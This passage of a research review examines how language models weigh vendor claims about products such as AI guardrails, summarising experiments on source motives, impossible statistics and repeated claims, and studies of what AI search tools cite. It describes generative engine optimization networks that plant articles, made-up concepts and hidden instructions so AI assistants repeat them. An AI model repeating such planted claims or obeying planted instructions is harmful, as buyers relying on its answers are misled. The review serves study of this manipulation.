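| Vendor | The vendor pages themselves | Starting point |
| Neutral | The same amount of neutral text about the same products | Difference from the vendor version: the effect of promotion |
| Unrelated | The same amount of ordinary web text | Difference from the neutral version: the effect of reading about the products at all |

The neutral text could explain how each product works without judging how well it works. Deleting the vendor pages would be a poorer test, because the model would also have less information about the products and might give vaguer answers. If unpaid retellings of vendor claims stay in the training text, AWS's 99% figure will remain in all three versions, so the team should repeat the comparison with the retellings replaced too.

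Each version would then go through the same chat training, and the team would repeat this process several times with different random settings. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or a few thousand hours on a single modern AI chip, which a well-funded university group could afford. But all three versions would already have been trained on vendor pages in the main stage, so the test would measure only the effect of further exposure. Measuring the effect of removing vendor pages completely would require training a model from scratch, probably a smaller one.

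The questions should cover products that independent researchers have tested, such as the five guardrails in the 2025 benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues. The team would ask each question in several wordings with search switched off. They should also ask about a typical guardrail and an invented one. If vendor pages raised the model's estimate for the invented product, the optimism would extend beyond the brands in the training text. Questions about made-up companies in other industries would show whether the model had become more credulous in general.

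In the earlier example, a guardrail has an advertised detection rate of 99% and a tested rate of 80%. Suppose the vendor version of the model answers 95% and the neutral version answers 88%. Their weights on the vendor's figure are 0.79 and 0.42, so promotion added 0.37. The seven-percentage-point shift would be evidence of an effect even if nobody had tested the product. Judging whether the effect did any harm requires the independent figure, because if the guardrail really caught 94% of attacks, the marketing would have made the model more accurate.

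## Experiments on whether models discount an interested source

A careful reader who sees a vendor praise its own product asks how likely the vendor would be to praise a bad one. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a number:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the product is good / chance of the evidence if it is bad)

Suppose a buyer puts the odds that a guardrail is good at 1 to 1. An independent test passes 90% of good guardrails and 20% of bad ones. Vendors praise every good guardrail and 95% of bad ones.

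| Evidence | Ratio of the two chances | Buyer's belief that the guardrail is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| It passes the independent test | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 82% |
| Its vendor praises it | 1.00 / 0.95 = 1.05 | 51% |

The vendor's praise is very weak evidence because the buyer would probably have seen it whether or not the guardrail worked. If ten websites copy the press release, the buyer's confidence in the guardrail should stay at 51%, since the copies add no new evidence. A reader who mistook the copies for ten independent tests would multiply the odds by 4.5 ten times and reach about 3.4 million to 1 in the guardrail's favour.

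Buyers can still learn from what vendors say. The 95% is an assumption, and it would be lower if false claims were risky. If fear of an FTC order meant that only half of the vendors with bad guardrails would praise them, a vendor's praise would raise the buyer's belief to 67%.

In the training experiments, models were poor at this kind of discounting. Notices that the documents were false did little to weaken the models' belief in plausible claims. Models have a better opportunity to discount a claim when they use retrieval, because the input can include both the claim and information about who made it.

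### Recommendations from people with something to gain

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested models with a guessing game. Two copies of the same model estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The second player had harder images with the same answers, and could revise its guess after seeing the first player's number. That number was either deliberate advice or an answer the second player had "spied". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their guesses less towards advice than towards spied answers, as people do. They also shifted their guesses less when the players were competing.

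For a finer test, the team borrowed a mathematical model from psychology that calculates how far a rational listener should trust a recommendation. It assumes that speakers care about a mixture of the listener's interests and their own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The chance that the speaker makes recommendation u depends on what a trusting listener would do next:

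P(u) ∝ exp(β × Σₐ joint reward(a) × π(a | u))

In this formula, π(a | u) is the probability that a trusting listener takes action a after hearing u, and β sets how strongly the speaker pursues the reward. The rational listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the option's quality from the recommendation. A selfish speaker with a large commission would recommend the option whatever its quality, so the recommendation is weak evidence, like the vendor's praise in the example.

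Wu and colleagues applied this to recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. The person making the recommendation was a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover, and stood to gain $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Each language model rated the quality of the option and, in separate conversations, how much it trusted the person and how attractive the payment was. The researchers fed the trust and payment ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with the quality ratings.

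GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.91 with the predictions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The other three large chat models scored between 0.79 and 0.88, and all four matched human judgments more closely, at 0.92 to 0.94. Three small models did much worse, at 0.29 to 0.61. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also did worse, with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the listener but −0.14 when it advised a user, which is the role a buyer would give it.

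The team then tested the models on real advertising, using transcripts of 300 randomly chosen sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The advertisers included NordVPN, which sells a security product, but there are no separate results for it. The researchers masked brand names so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each model rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the benefit of the deal to the channel, under four versions of the prompt.

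| Model | Simple recommendations | YouTube sponsorships | YouTube, with a reminder about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The low correlations mean that the models' product ratings hardly followed their own judgments of the channel's motives. They don't show that the models believed the advertisements, because a model that called every product mediocre would also produce a correlation near zero. Every segment was a paid promotion, so the motives probably varied less than in the simple task, which alone would lower the correlation. The transcripts also contain product details that could reasonably affect a rating but that the rational model leaves out.

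The reminder was one sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product. It raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.18, still far below the level in the simple task. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o's correlation under one prompt fell from 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts to about zero for the longest. A vendor's white paper is usually much longer than a sponsored segment, so its details could distract a model even more.

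### Impossible statistics

White papers often support their claims with sample sizes, error margins and other precise figures. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026), both at Amazon, tested whether models check such figures when sources disagree. They wrote workplace chat threads in which four sources give conflicting estimates and someone asks an AI assistant for the best one. The threads cover customer retention, advertising returns and the spread of a disease.

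In the retention thread, an analyst reports that a company keeps 75% of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts. One version gives a plausible 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. Another gives 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossibly narrow for so few accounts. Sampling error alone would make the interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to 0.06 points would take about eight million accounts.

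Pradhan and Goley calculated the weight on the analyst the same way as the weight on a vendor's figure, but used the average of the other sources in place of the test result. A weight of 0 means the model's answer matches that average, and a weight of 1 means it matches the analyst's figure.

The experiment included six models, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.4. When the analyst disagreed with all three other sources, a bare claim had an average weight of about 0.1. Adding a suitable method and valid statistics raised the weight to 0.56, while adding the same method with impossible statistics raised it to 0.51. Relative to the method alone, impossible statistics increased the weight by about 74% as much as valid ones did.

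When asked to review the retention claim by itself rather than compare sources, each model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. That setting encourages suspicion, since the models also criticised every valid claim. Even there, they missed a subtler flaw in the advertising thread most of the time. In the full retention thread, the models whose reasoning was available questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and about half to three-quarters of the time they endorsed the analyst anyway. Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but still described the analyst's figure as the "most methodologically rigorous" and adopted it exactly.

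When the analyst described a method that didn't suit the question, the claim had little more influence than a bare one. To find out why, Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models. The classifiers could distinguish suitable from unsuitable methods even on a subject they hadn't been trained on, with scores of 0.83 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. They could not distinguish valid from impossible statistics in the same way (0.52 and 0.56), although they could when the model saw the claim alone.

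The most influential version of the claim included a sensible method, a sample size and an exact result, as a competent white paper does. Suppose three independent tests find that a guardrail catches 80% of attacks, and a white paper reports 99% with a method and statistics. If a model gave the white paper the average weight of 0.56, it would answer about 91%. If the 99% instead appeared on a product page without support, and the model gave it a weight of 0.1, it would answer about 82%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the experiment used chat threads rather than web pages, and the dissenting source was a colleague rather than a seller.

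The researchers also tried adding instructions. Telling the models to evaluate all the sources critically made almost no difference. A checklist naming the exact kinds of error had a larger effect, shown here as the weight on the analyst:

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
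| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, since every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures support a somewhat more favourable reading, because the checklist widened the gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.04 to 0.18 on average. Opus, Sonnet and GPT 5.4 gave valid statistics about twice the weight of impossible ones when they had the checklist. But two of the models gave impossible statistics more weight with the checklist than without it, and a buyer would rarely know in advance which errors to list.

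In an appendix experiment, disclosing a conflict of interest changed the weight models gave the analyst by +0.018 on average, compared with +0.445 for adding a method and valid statistics to a bare claim. This is weak evidence that models ignore conflicts of interest, because the disclosures are indirect. In the retention thread, the analyst adds "Same model I built when I sourced them", which suggests a stake in the deal only to readers who know investment jargon. In the disease thread, the analyst mentions presenting the model at a conference, which sounds more like a credential. Models did respond to motives in Wu and colleagues' simple task, where the prompt gave the payment in dollars. The small print under a sponsored article is probably clearer than the analyst's hints but less prominent than a dollar figure.

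### Who made the claim, and how often it appears

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models trust some kinds of source more than others. They gave 13 open-weight models two contradictory tables about an invented person, product or place and asked which fact was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Because the subjects and sources were invented, the models couldn't rely on earlier knowledge of them.

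All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

Schuster and colleagues didn't include companies, so it is unclear where a vendor would rank. A sponsored article might benefit from the rank of the publication that carries it, if the page shows the publication's name more clearly than the sponsor's. A preference for newspapers, which is sensible in general, would then help the vendor.

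Repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a contradictory claim from social media, and presented that claim in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 percentage points |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 percentage points |
| One table naming two accounts | 6.2 percentage points |

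Repetition by the same account adds no evidence, although a second account might. The models responded mostly to the repeated text and very little to the number of sources, which is the mistake in the press-release example. Telling them that repetition shouldn't influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training reduced the effect more. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut it by more than three-quarters, so the bias isn't unavoidable in language models.

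The test used short tables and multiple-choice questions and gave the models no opportunity to reason. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) is closer to the case of news sites that repeat a press release. It reports tests on 320 claims, including lies about invented people, supported by different numbers of news reports. Two models run on a local computer accepted far more lies when the number of reports rose from one to three. They ignored a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took such notes into account and treated identical reports differently from reports in different words.

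That is encouraging, but the experimenters told the models where each report came from. A model that reads AWS's 99% figure on five websites, each wording it differently, would have to work out for itself that all five rely on AWS. Gemini Flash, a lighter model in the same tests, accepted even a single unverified report 93% of the time, so copies could do little to raise that rate.

### Sponsored tags and sellers' own endorsements

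Online shops often mark paid placements, which makes them a simple place to test whether models discount advertising. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop and asked three models to choose one of eight products, such as toothpastes or washing machines. They randomized each product's position, price, ratings and tags, which included "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", a badge representing the shop's own endorsement. The table shows how each tag would change a product's chance of selection from a starting point of 10%.

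| Model | No tag | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 7.9% | 42.6% |

All three models discounted sponsored products slightly, which may be about right. A sponsored tag means the seller paid for a better position, which is not strong evidence that the toothpaste is bad. The response to "Overall Pick" is harder to judge, because a shop may know which products customers return, but many shops also earn a commission on sales. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would treat a vendor's own ranked list as an endorsement or as an advertisement.

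Sellers can also influence the AI shopper's choice without paying for a tag. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopper, and told it not to invent features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. The share did not change significantly in three-quarters of the cases, but in some it rose by more than 20 points.

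Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase a single sentence of praise can offset. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. On headphones, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a 19.8% higher price for GPT-4o, but only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet. Part of the difference comes from Claude Sonnet's stronger reaction to price, since it still favoured the endorsed headphones when the prices were equal.

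The endorsement's relevance did affect GPT-4o's response. The same sentence about audio experts had an effect of only 1.9% when the product was a coffee machine. But the sentence names no expert, and nothing in the prompt supports it. Large numbers also increased the effect, from 0.7% for "a popular choice" to 21.4% for a claim to be the best-selling model, with over 100,000 customers. A large customer base can be evidence of quality if the figure is true, and the researchers treated all the claims as true. The model had no way to confirm them, so made-up claims would presumably have had the same effect.

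Together with the mock-shop results, this suggests that models may discount a visible advertising label but give credit to unsupported praise written by the seller. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and tasks. Security buyers also face a different choice, since two guardrails rarely differ in only one sentence of their descriptions.

### A preference for text written by models

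Vendors may gain an advantage by using language models to write their pages. In *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), researchers had GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, using the facts in the originals. They then showed eight models both versions and asked which product to choose. Seven of the models chose the product with GPT-4's description between 79% and 96% of the time, even though both descriptions were of the same product. Descriptions by the older GPT-3.5 had a smaller advantage.

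GPT-4 may have written better descriptions, so the team asked research assistants to compare the texts without telling them who wrote each one. The assistants preferred GPT-4's version in only 28% of comparisons, which makes better writing a less likely explanation, though the assistants were few and weren't real shoppers. For summaries of scientific papers, they preferred GPT-4's version 60% of the time, so the models' preference for GPT-4's summaries might be partly justified.

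A vendor doesn't seem to need to use the same model as its customers to benefit from models' preference for model-written text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed data from the published version of the study, in which five models wrote descriptions and the same five chose between them. After adjusting for how appealing each model's text was and how strongly each model favoured model-written text, he found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. The pooled estimate was 1.9 percentage points, and the test would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more.

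These experiments measured which descriptions models chose, not whether they believed efficacy claims. If the preference extends to retrieved pages, models could favour a vendor's polished page over an engineer's hand-written account of testing the product. That advantage would shrink as independent testers also began writing with language models.

### Newer models and human readers

Most of the models in these experiments are old, and even GPT 5.4 has successors. The results don't show a clear trend from which to predict how newer models would do. Larger models took motives into account better than smaller ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used information about shared sources. But the reasoning models did worse than ordinary chat models in Wu and colleagues' simple task, and some of the strongest models that Pradhan and Goley tested gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones.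 Turning reasoning on or off didn't change this in the four models where they could compare the two settings.

People make many of the same mistakes as models. Pradhan and Goley cite an experiment in which meaningless equations made research look better to non-experts. Schuster and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement more accurate if they have seen it before, sometimes even when its source isn't credible. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites human studies of correlation neglect, the habit of treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent. A buyer who reads ten copies of a press release may therefore be no better off than one who asks a model.

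Comparing a model's errors with people's is a fair way to judge whether it makes buyers worse off, but a model can do as well as people and still be unreliable. A popular model can also repeat one mistake to everyone who asks, whereas human readers differ in what they read and whom they trust. A buyer who sees only the model's summary may miss clues on the original page, such as the company's logo or a sponsorship notice.

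Buyers may not correct a slanted answer either. In two experiments with 2,012 people, reported in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot promoting randomly chosen sponsored e-books led many more people to select them than ordinary placement in search results did. When participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, the researchers found no significant sign that those persuaded by the chatbot valued their books less. But choosing an e-book is a matter of taste, while a bank that chose a guardrail this way could be making a mistake it might not discover until an attack got through.

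## What AI search tools cite, and how companies try to be cited

A model's ability to weigh a vendor's page matters only if its search returns that page. AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cite some of the pages behind their answers, so researchers can count which kinds of sites they cite. In some counts, most citations go to earned media, the marketing term for coverage by third parties, while in others most go to sellers' own pages.

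### Press coverage or sellers' own pages

*Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) compared how Google and GPT-4o with web search answered the same ranking questions about consumer products. For US questions about software, 72.7% of GPT-4o's citations led to earned media and 26.7% to brands' own sites. Google's results were 45.4% earned media, 43.7% brand sites and 10.9% social media. In a separate test on consumer electronics, earned media supplied about 94% of the citations from GPT-4o and Claude but only 53% of Perplexity's.

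A year later, the order looked different in Chen and Koudas's study of answers about home internet from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They found that 64.3% of ChatGPT's citations led to the internet providers' own websites, compared with 16.8% of Gemini's. In their second market, software for architecture and construction firms, about half of each tool's citations led to vendors' sites.

Marketing firms also report high shares. According to Compare the Cloud's *Competitors are quietly shaping what AI says about your brand*, the consultancy Hard Numbers found that companies recommending themselves made up 70% of the sources influencing AI answers about UK financial technology. When it asked ChatGPT for reasons not to choose a given European software provider, competitors' content shaped 70% of the responses. The article doesn't define "influencing" or "shaped" or give the number of prompts,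 so these percentages are hard to interpret.

DerivateX (2026), a search-marketing agency, found that vendors writing about themselves supplied 51% of ChatGPT's sources across 40 categories of business software. Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, analysed more than 100,000 answers that his company, Ranqo, collected while tracking how often AI tools mention its customers. About 78% of the citations went to company websites, and most of those belonged to companies other than the tracked brand.

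| Study | Subject of the questions | Tool | Citations to companies' own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chen | Best software products, US | GPT-4o | 26.7% |
| Chen and Koudas | US home internet | ChatGPT | 64.3% |
| Chen and Koudas | US home internet | Gemini | 16.8% |
| Chen and Koudas | Software for construction firms | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | About half |
| DerivateX | 40 kinds of business software | ChatGPT | 51% |
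| Kumar | Markets of over 100 brands | Five tools | About 78% |

### Why the counts differ

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. The home internet questions covered prices, equipment and customer support as well as comparisons between providers. A provider's own page is the natural source for its prices, so ChatGPT's 64.3% doesn't show that it relies on sellers' opinions of themselves.

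Chen and Chen sorted questions about consumer products into three types and compared what AI search tools cited for each. When the question compared products, earned media dominated the citations in every tool. Brand pages became more common when the user was ready to buy, as in "Buy iPhone 15 online". For general questions, such as how a type of television works, Perplexity cited brand sites more than the other tools did.

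But the Hard Numbers questions also compared products, and sellers' pages still dominated, probably because few outsiders write about such products. Many magazines test laptops, but hardly any test platforms for building banking services into other companies' apps, so the companies that sell these platforms write most of the comparisons. Questions about reasons to avoid a provider are even more likely to turn up sellers' pages, because the provider's competitors have the strongest motive to publish an answer. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it by asking different types of question about the same niche products.

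How often AI tools cite vendors also varies by tool, but the pattern differs between studies. In June 2026, the marketing agency Overthink Group (2026) ran 1,263 prompts about 250 niche categories of business software for a week, then examined the 100 websites that each tool cited most. Vendors owned about three-quarters of these websites for Gemini and for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, but only about a quarter for ChatGPT and Perplexity. In the home-internet study, however, ChatGPT cited sellers far more than Gemini did. A finding that one tool cites more independent sources than another may therefore hold only for the questions in that study.

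### Earned media and sponsored articles

An AI search tool that cites a high share of earned media may still be citing articles that companies paid for. Chen and Chen had a language model label whole websites as brand, social or earned, and gave forbes.com as an example of earned media. This method misses sponsored articles, as does a count by web address, so the "review" that accessiBe bought would count as earned media.

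A count that classifies citations by website would probably label some press releases as news. For example, the press release with DerivateX's 51% figure appeared on a radio station's website. So did one in which GrackerAI (2026), which sells marketing services to security companies, announced that 73% of the 100 security vendors in its test received no citations from ChatGPT.

Some studies count third-party pages instead, but a third party can be a competitor. DerivateX also reported that 87.4% of the citations attached to ChatGPT's software recommendations did not lead to the recommended vendor's site. If this figure and the 51% describe the same citations, at least 38% of them led to a different vendor's site. Many of those pages could be vendors' own ranked lists, which also name rivals. Solis's *What It Takes for SaaS Brands to Win in AI Search* counts "peer software vendors" as a type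 of external evidence.

Other third-party pages don't help a buyer judge how well a product works, even if vendors didn't pay for them. Overthink Group identified a set of spam sites that publish thousands of machine-written lists under invented authors' names. These sites received 14.5% of ChatGPT's citations and 11.3% of Perplexity's, but less than 0.5% of those from Gemini and AI Overviews. One site named Adobe Express the best "slideshow presentation software" but left it off its list of the best "slides presentation software".

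The earned share is therefore best read as an upper limit on the independent share. To estimate how much lower the independent share is, researchers would have to check a random sample of cited pages for sponsorship notices and compare their text with vendors' announcements, and they would still miss undisclosed payments.

### Security and AI safety products

The breakdowns for security products come from companies with something to sell. GrackerAI's *The State of AI Search Visibility in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that vendors' pages appear more often in answers to technical questions, such as how two kinds of security software differ, and almost disappear when buyers ask for the best product. This matches the effect of question type in consumer electronics. However, GrackerAI may have expected the pattern, since it cites a September 2025 University of Toronto study, apparently the one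 by Chen and Chen, as confirmation.

GrackerAI (2026) reported in February that vendors received 14% of more than 4,800 citations in six AI tools' answers to security buyers' questions. According to the same page, 48% of ChatGPT's citations on security went to Wikipedia. GrackerAI's other report gives almost the same figure for Wikipedia, but takes it from Profound's general analysis of 30 million citations. Wikipedia doesn't recommend products, so buyers' questions about security products would be unlikely to lead to it as often as questions in general do. This makes both the 48% and the 14% hard to trust.

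Temso's *The Websites AI Trusts When Recommending Cybersecurity Brands (Q3 2026)* (2026) compared the websites that five tools cited for security software. Google's two tools, AI Mode and AI Overviews, had the highest overlap, at 60%, while Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT had the lowest, at 3%. A buyer who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's will therefore see mostly different websites, but this is useful only if the websites don't all repeat the same vendor's claim.

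One advantage security software has over other niche products is that people discuss it. Reddit received only 1.4% of the citations in Overthink Group's study, but many of the most-cited threads were about security software. These threads may include complaints that no vendor would publish, though companies also promote themselves on Reddit.

No one appears to have done a similar count for guardrails, AI-text detectors or deepfake detectors. If these products follow the pattern of other niche software, an AI search tool would mostly cite AWS's own pages when a bank asks how AWS's Automated Reasoning checks work. If the bank asks for the best guardrail, the tool would mostly cite ranked lists, some of them written by guardrail vendors.

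### The business of placing content

Companies can pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI tools cite or recommend their brand. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found 13 GEO providers in the Chinese and English markets, with advertised entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Some providers only monitor AI answers or rewrite a client's pages, while others also publish articles through accounts on public platforms.

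In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one publishing network in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched for the other brands those accounts promoted, found more accounts, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, copied titles from other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

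The researchers analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Payment is certain only for the two articles they ordered. They inferred the rest from titles and posting patterns, although a hand check of 72 accounts supported their rule for identifying network members.

The articles seem to be written for machines. The network's median account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, had nine followers. Ranked lists and other buying guides grew from 16% of the promotional articles on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search.

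In October 2026, the researchers asked nine AI tools buyers' questions that the network had targeted. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 different pages the tools cited. Counting every page that named the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. Neither figure describes AI answers in general, because the researchers chose questions the network had targeted.

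Network accounts had written 18% of the pages cited by Wenxin, the AI assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, but none of those cited by ChatGPT. Wenxin found the network's articles mainly on Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. Some other tools cited copies of the articles on other websites.

It is less clear whether the articles made the tools recommend the clients. Answers to a second set of questions, about 14 clients with long-running campaigns, named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand in its category 68% of the time. Clients that published more were not named more often. A sample of 14 could easily miss a moderate effect, but a separate test with 40 clients found the same result. Some clients were also known for other reasons, so the campaigns may not account for all of the 52%.

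In the clearest case of a repeated claim, accounts in the network had published 1,185 articles naming a bicycle brand, many of which called it the king in a "one king and four queens" ranking of makers. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews instead ranked an established rival first and attributed the brand's "king" title to commercial promotion.

Independent records can also influence answers alongside paid articles. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending its clients. Similarly, an answer about Workado's detector might mention the FTC's order, but most AI safety tools have no such record.

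Similar promotion occurs in English. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported on 3 June that moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum had banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. The moderators said sellers were flooding the forum to get their claims into chatbots' answers. They can see the posts but not the chatbots' searches, so their account is evidence that sellers tried to influence the answers, but not that they succeeded. Microsoft also reported in 2026 that companies had planted instructions for AI assistants to influence their recommendations.

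### The made-up concept

To test whether placement works, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles in April 2026, one on each of nine public platforms for each of three topics: a made-up concept, a made-up product, and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed. The articles contained invented phrases and numbers that the team could recognise in later answers. The team then questioned ten AI search tools every day for a week.

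| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating an invented phrase or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The two right-hand columns cover only the tools that cited the articles, starting from the day each tool first cited one. Across all ten tools over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles.

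The simplest explanation for the gap is competition. Nobody else had written about the concept, so a search for it could return little else, while the opinion articles competed with everything already published on their subject. The product was also invented, and no other page mentioned it. But the questions about it covered which product suits a situation, how products compare and whether to buy, so its articles probably competed with pages about real products. Liu and colleagues don't attribute the gap to a single cause, because the topics differed in several ways.

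A larger follow-up repeated the concept's success. The team invented ten more topics, including products, foods and places, and published only three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one tool's answers, and the median topic was cited by five of the ten tools. Made-up products can therefore appear in answers too, at least when few other pages fit the question.

For guardrails, this suggests that the risk depends on how the buyer asks. A question about the best guardrail should return pages from many vendors and perhaps a benchmark, while a question about one new guardrail by name will mostly return text that originates with its maker. The risk is greatest for a new category of product, because even a general question may lead to the company that coined the name. For example, a start-up could invent the term "conversation firewall" and publish ten articles on why every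 bank needs one. If nobody else has written about it, a bank that asks an AI search tool what a conversation firewall is will get an answer based on the start-up's articles.

A rough calculation shows how scarce independent pages affect citations. Take the new guardrail from the earlier example, with 40 pages about it, only two of them independent tests. If ChatGPT read 26 of the 40 at random and cited three of those at random (its average numbers in the home-internet study), the chances would be

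chance of reading at least one test = 1 − (14/40 × 13/39) = 88%

chance of citing at least one test = 1 − (38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38) = 15%

If half of the 40 pages were independent, the second figure would be about 88%. Real tools rank pages rather than picking them at random, so a good ranking could favour the tests. But the buyer of a new product would usually see no independent source among the citations, even if the tool had read one.

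Liu and colleagues also bought GEO for $14. They gave a vendor a made-up research topic, and the vendor published 13 posts about it on five Chinese platforms within 28 minutes. Within another hour, the Chinese assistant Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated the invented terms. This was a single purchase on a topic without competition, so it doesn't show what $14 would buy in an established market.

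Removing a false claim from AI answers may take longer than planting it. After 11 days, the team deleted the 27 articles from the first experiment, but Doubao was still citing them when the test ended four days later. An exaggerated detection rate could likewise keep appearing in answers for some time after the vendor corrected it.

People who find a false figure through an AI tool may also spread it further. *Publish stats, get cited* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes the launch of a website with 50,000 invented statistics. Google removed the site from its index, but ChatGPT sent it more than 10,000 visits over seven months. More than 330 websites now link to it, and its numbers have appeared in an academic paper and a bank's investment research. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a GEO company, and the post is his own account.

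### What GEO can and can't change

GEO providers commonly advise companies to add features to their pages such as a block of frequently asked questions or schema.org markup, which labels a page's contents for machines. Chen and Koudas tested this advice by comparing pages across all websites, then comparing only pages on the same website.

| Feature | Difference in citations, across websites | Difference within a website |
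|---|---|---|
| Frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| schema.org markup | +7.5% | −5.3% |

All four features seem to help in the first comparison, but none makes a statistically significant difference within a website. Popular websites get more citations for other reasons and also use these features more often. For example, 43% of pages on the most-cited quarter of websites had an FAQ block, compared with 23% on the least-cited quarter. A GEO company that compared successful pages with unsuccessful ones would wrongly credit the features for the extra citations.

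Chen and Chen told companies to use schema.org markup "with extreme rigor" but did not test whether it helps. Mahe Chen and Nick Koudas, two of that paper's four authors, then ran the 2026 study that found no benefit.

Experiments on rewriting pages have also had mixed results. According to Chen and Chen, the 2024 paper that introduced GEO found that adding quotations, statistics and citations could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. Kumar reports that a later benchmark, C-SEO Bench, found that most such tactics don't help and several do harm. Chen and Koudas point out that these experiments give the model a fixed set of pages, so they can't show whether a tactic helps a page get retrieved.

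Retrieval appears to matter much more than page design. In the home-internet data, how often and how highly ChatGPT's search returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website, while all page features together explained 2.8%. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

Among pages on the same website, those with titles or paragraphs that matched users' questions more closely received more citations, about 15% more for each standard deviation. This may be why the spam sites do so well in ChatGPT, since they publish a separate list for almost every wording of a request, including "slide software", "slides software" and "slide show software".

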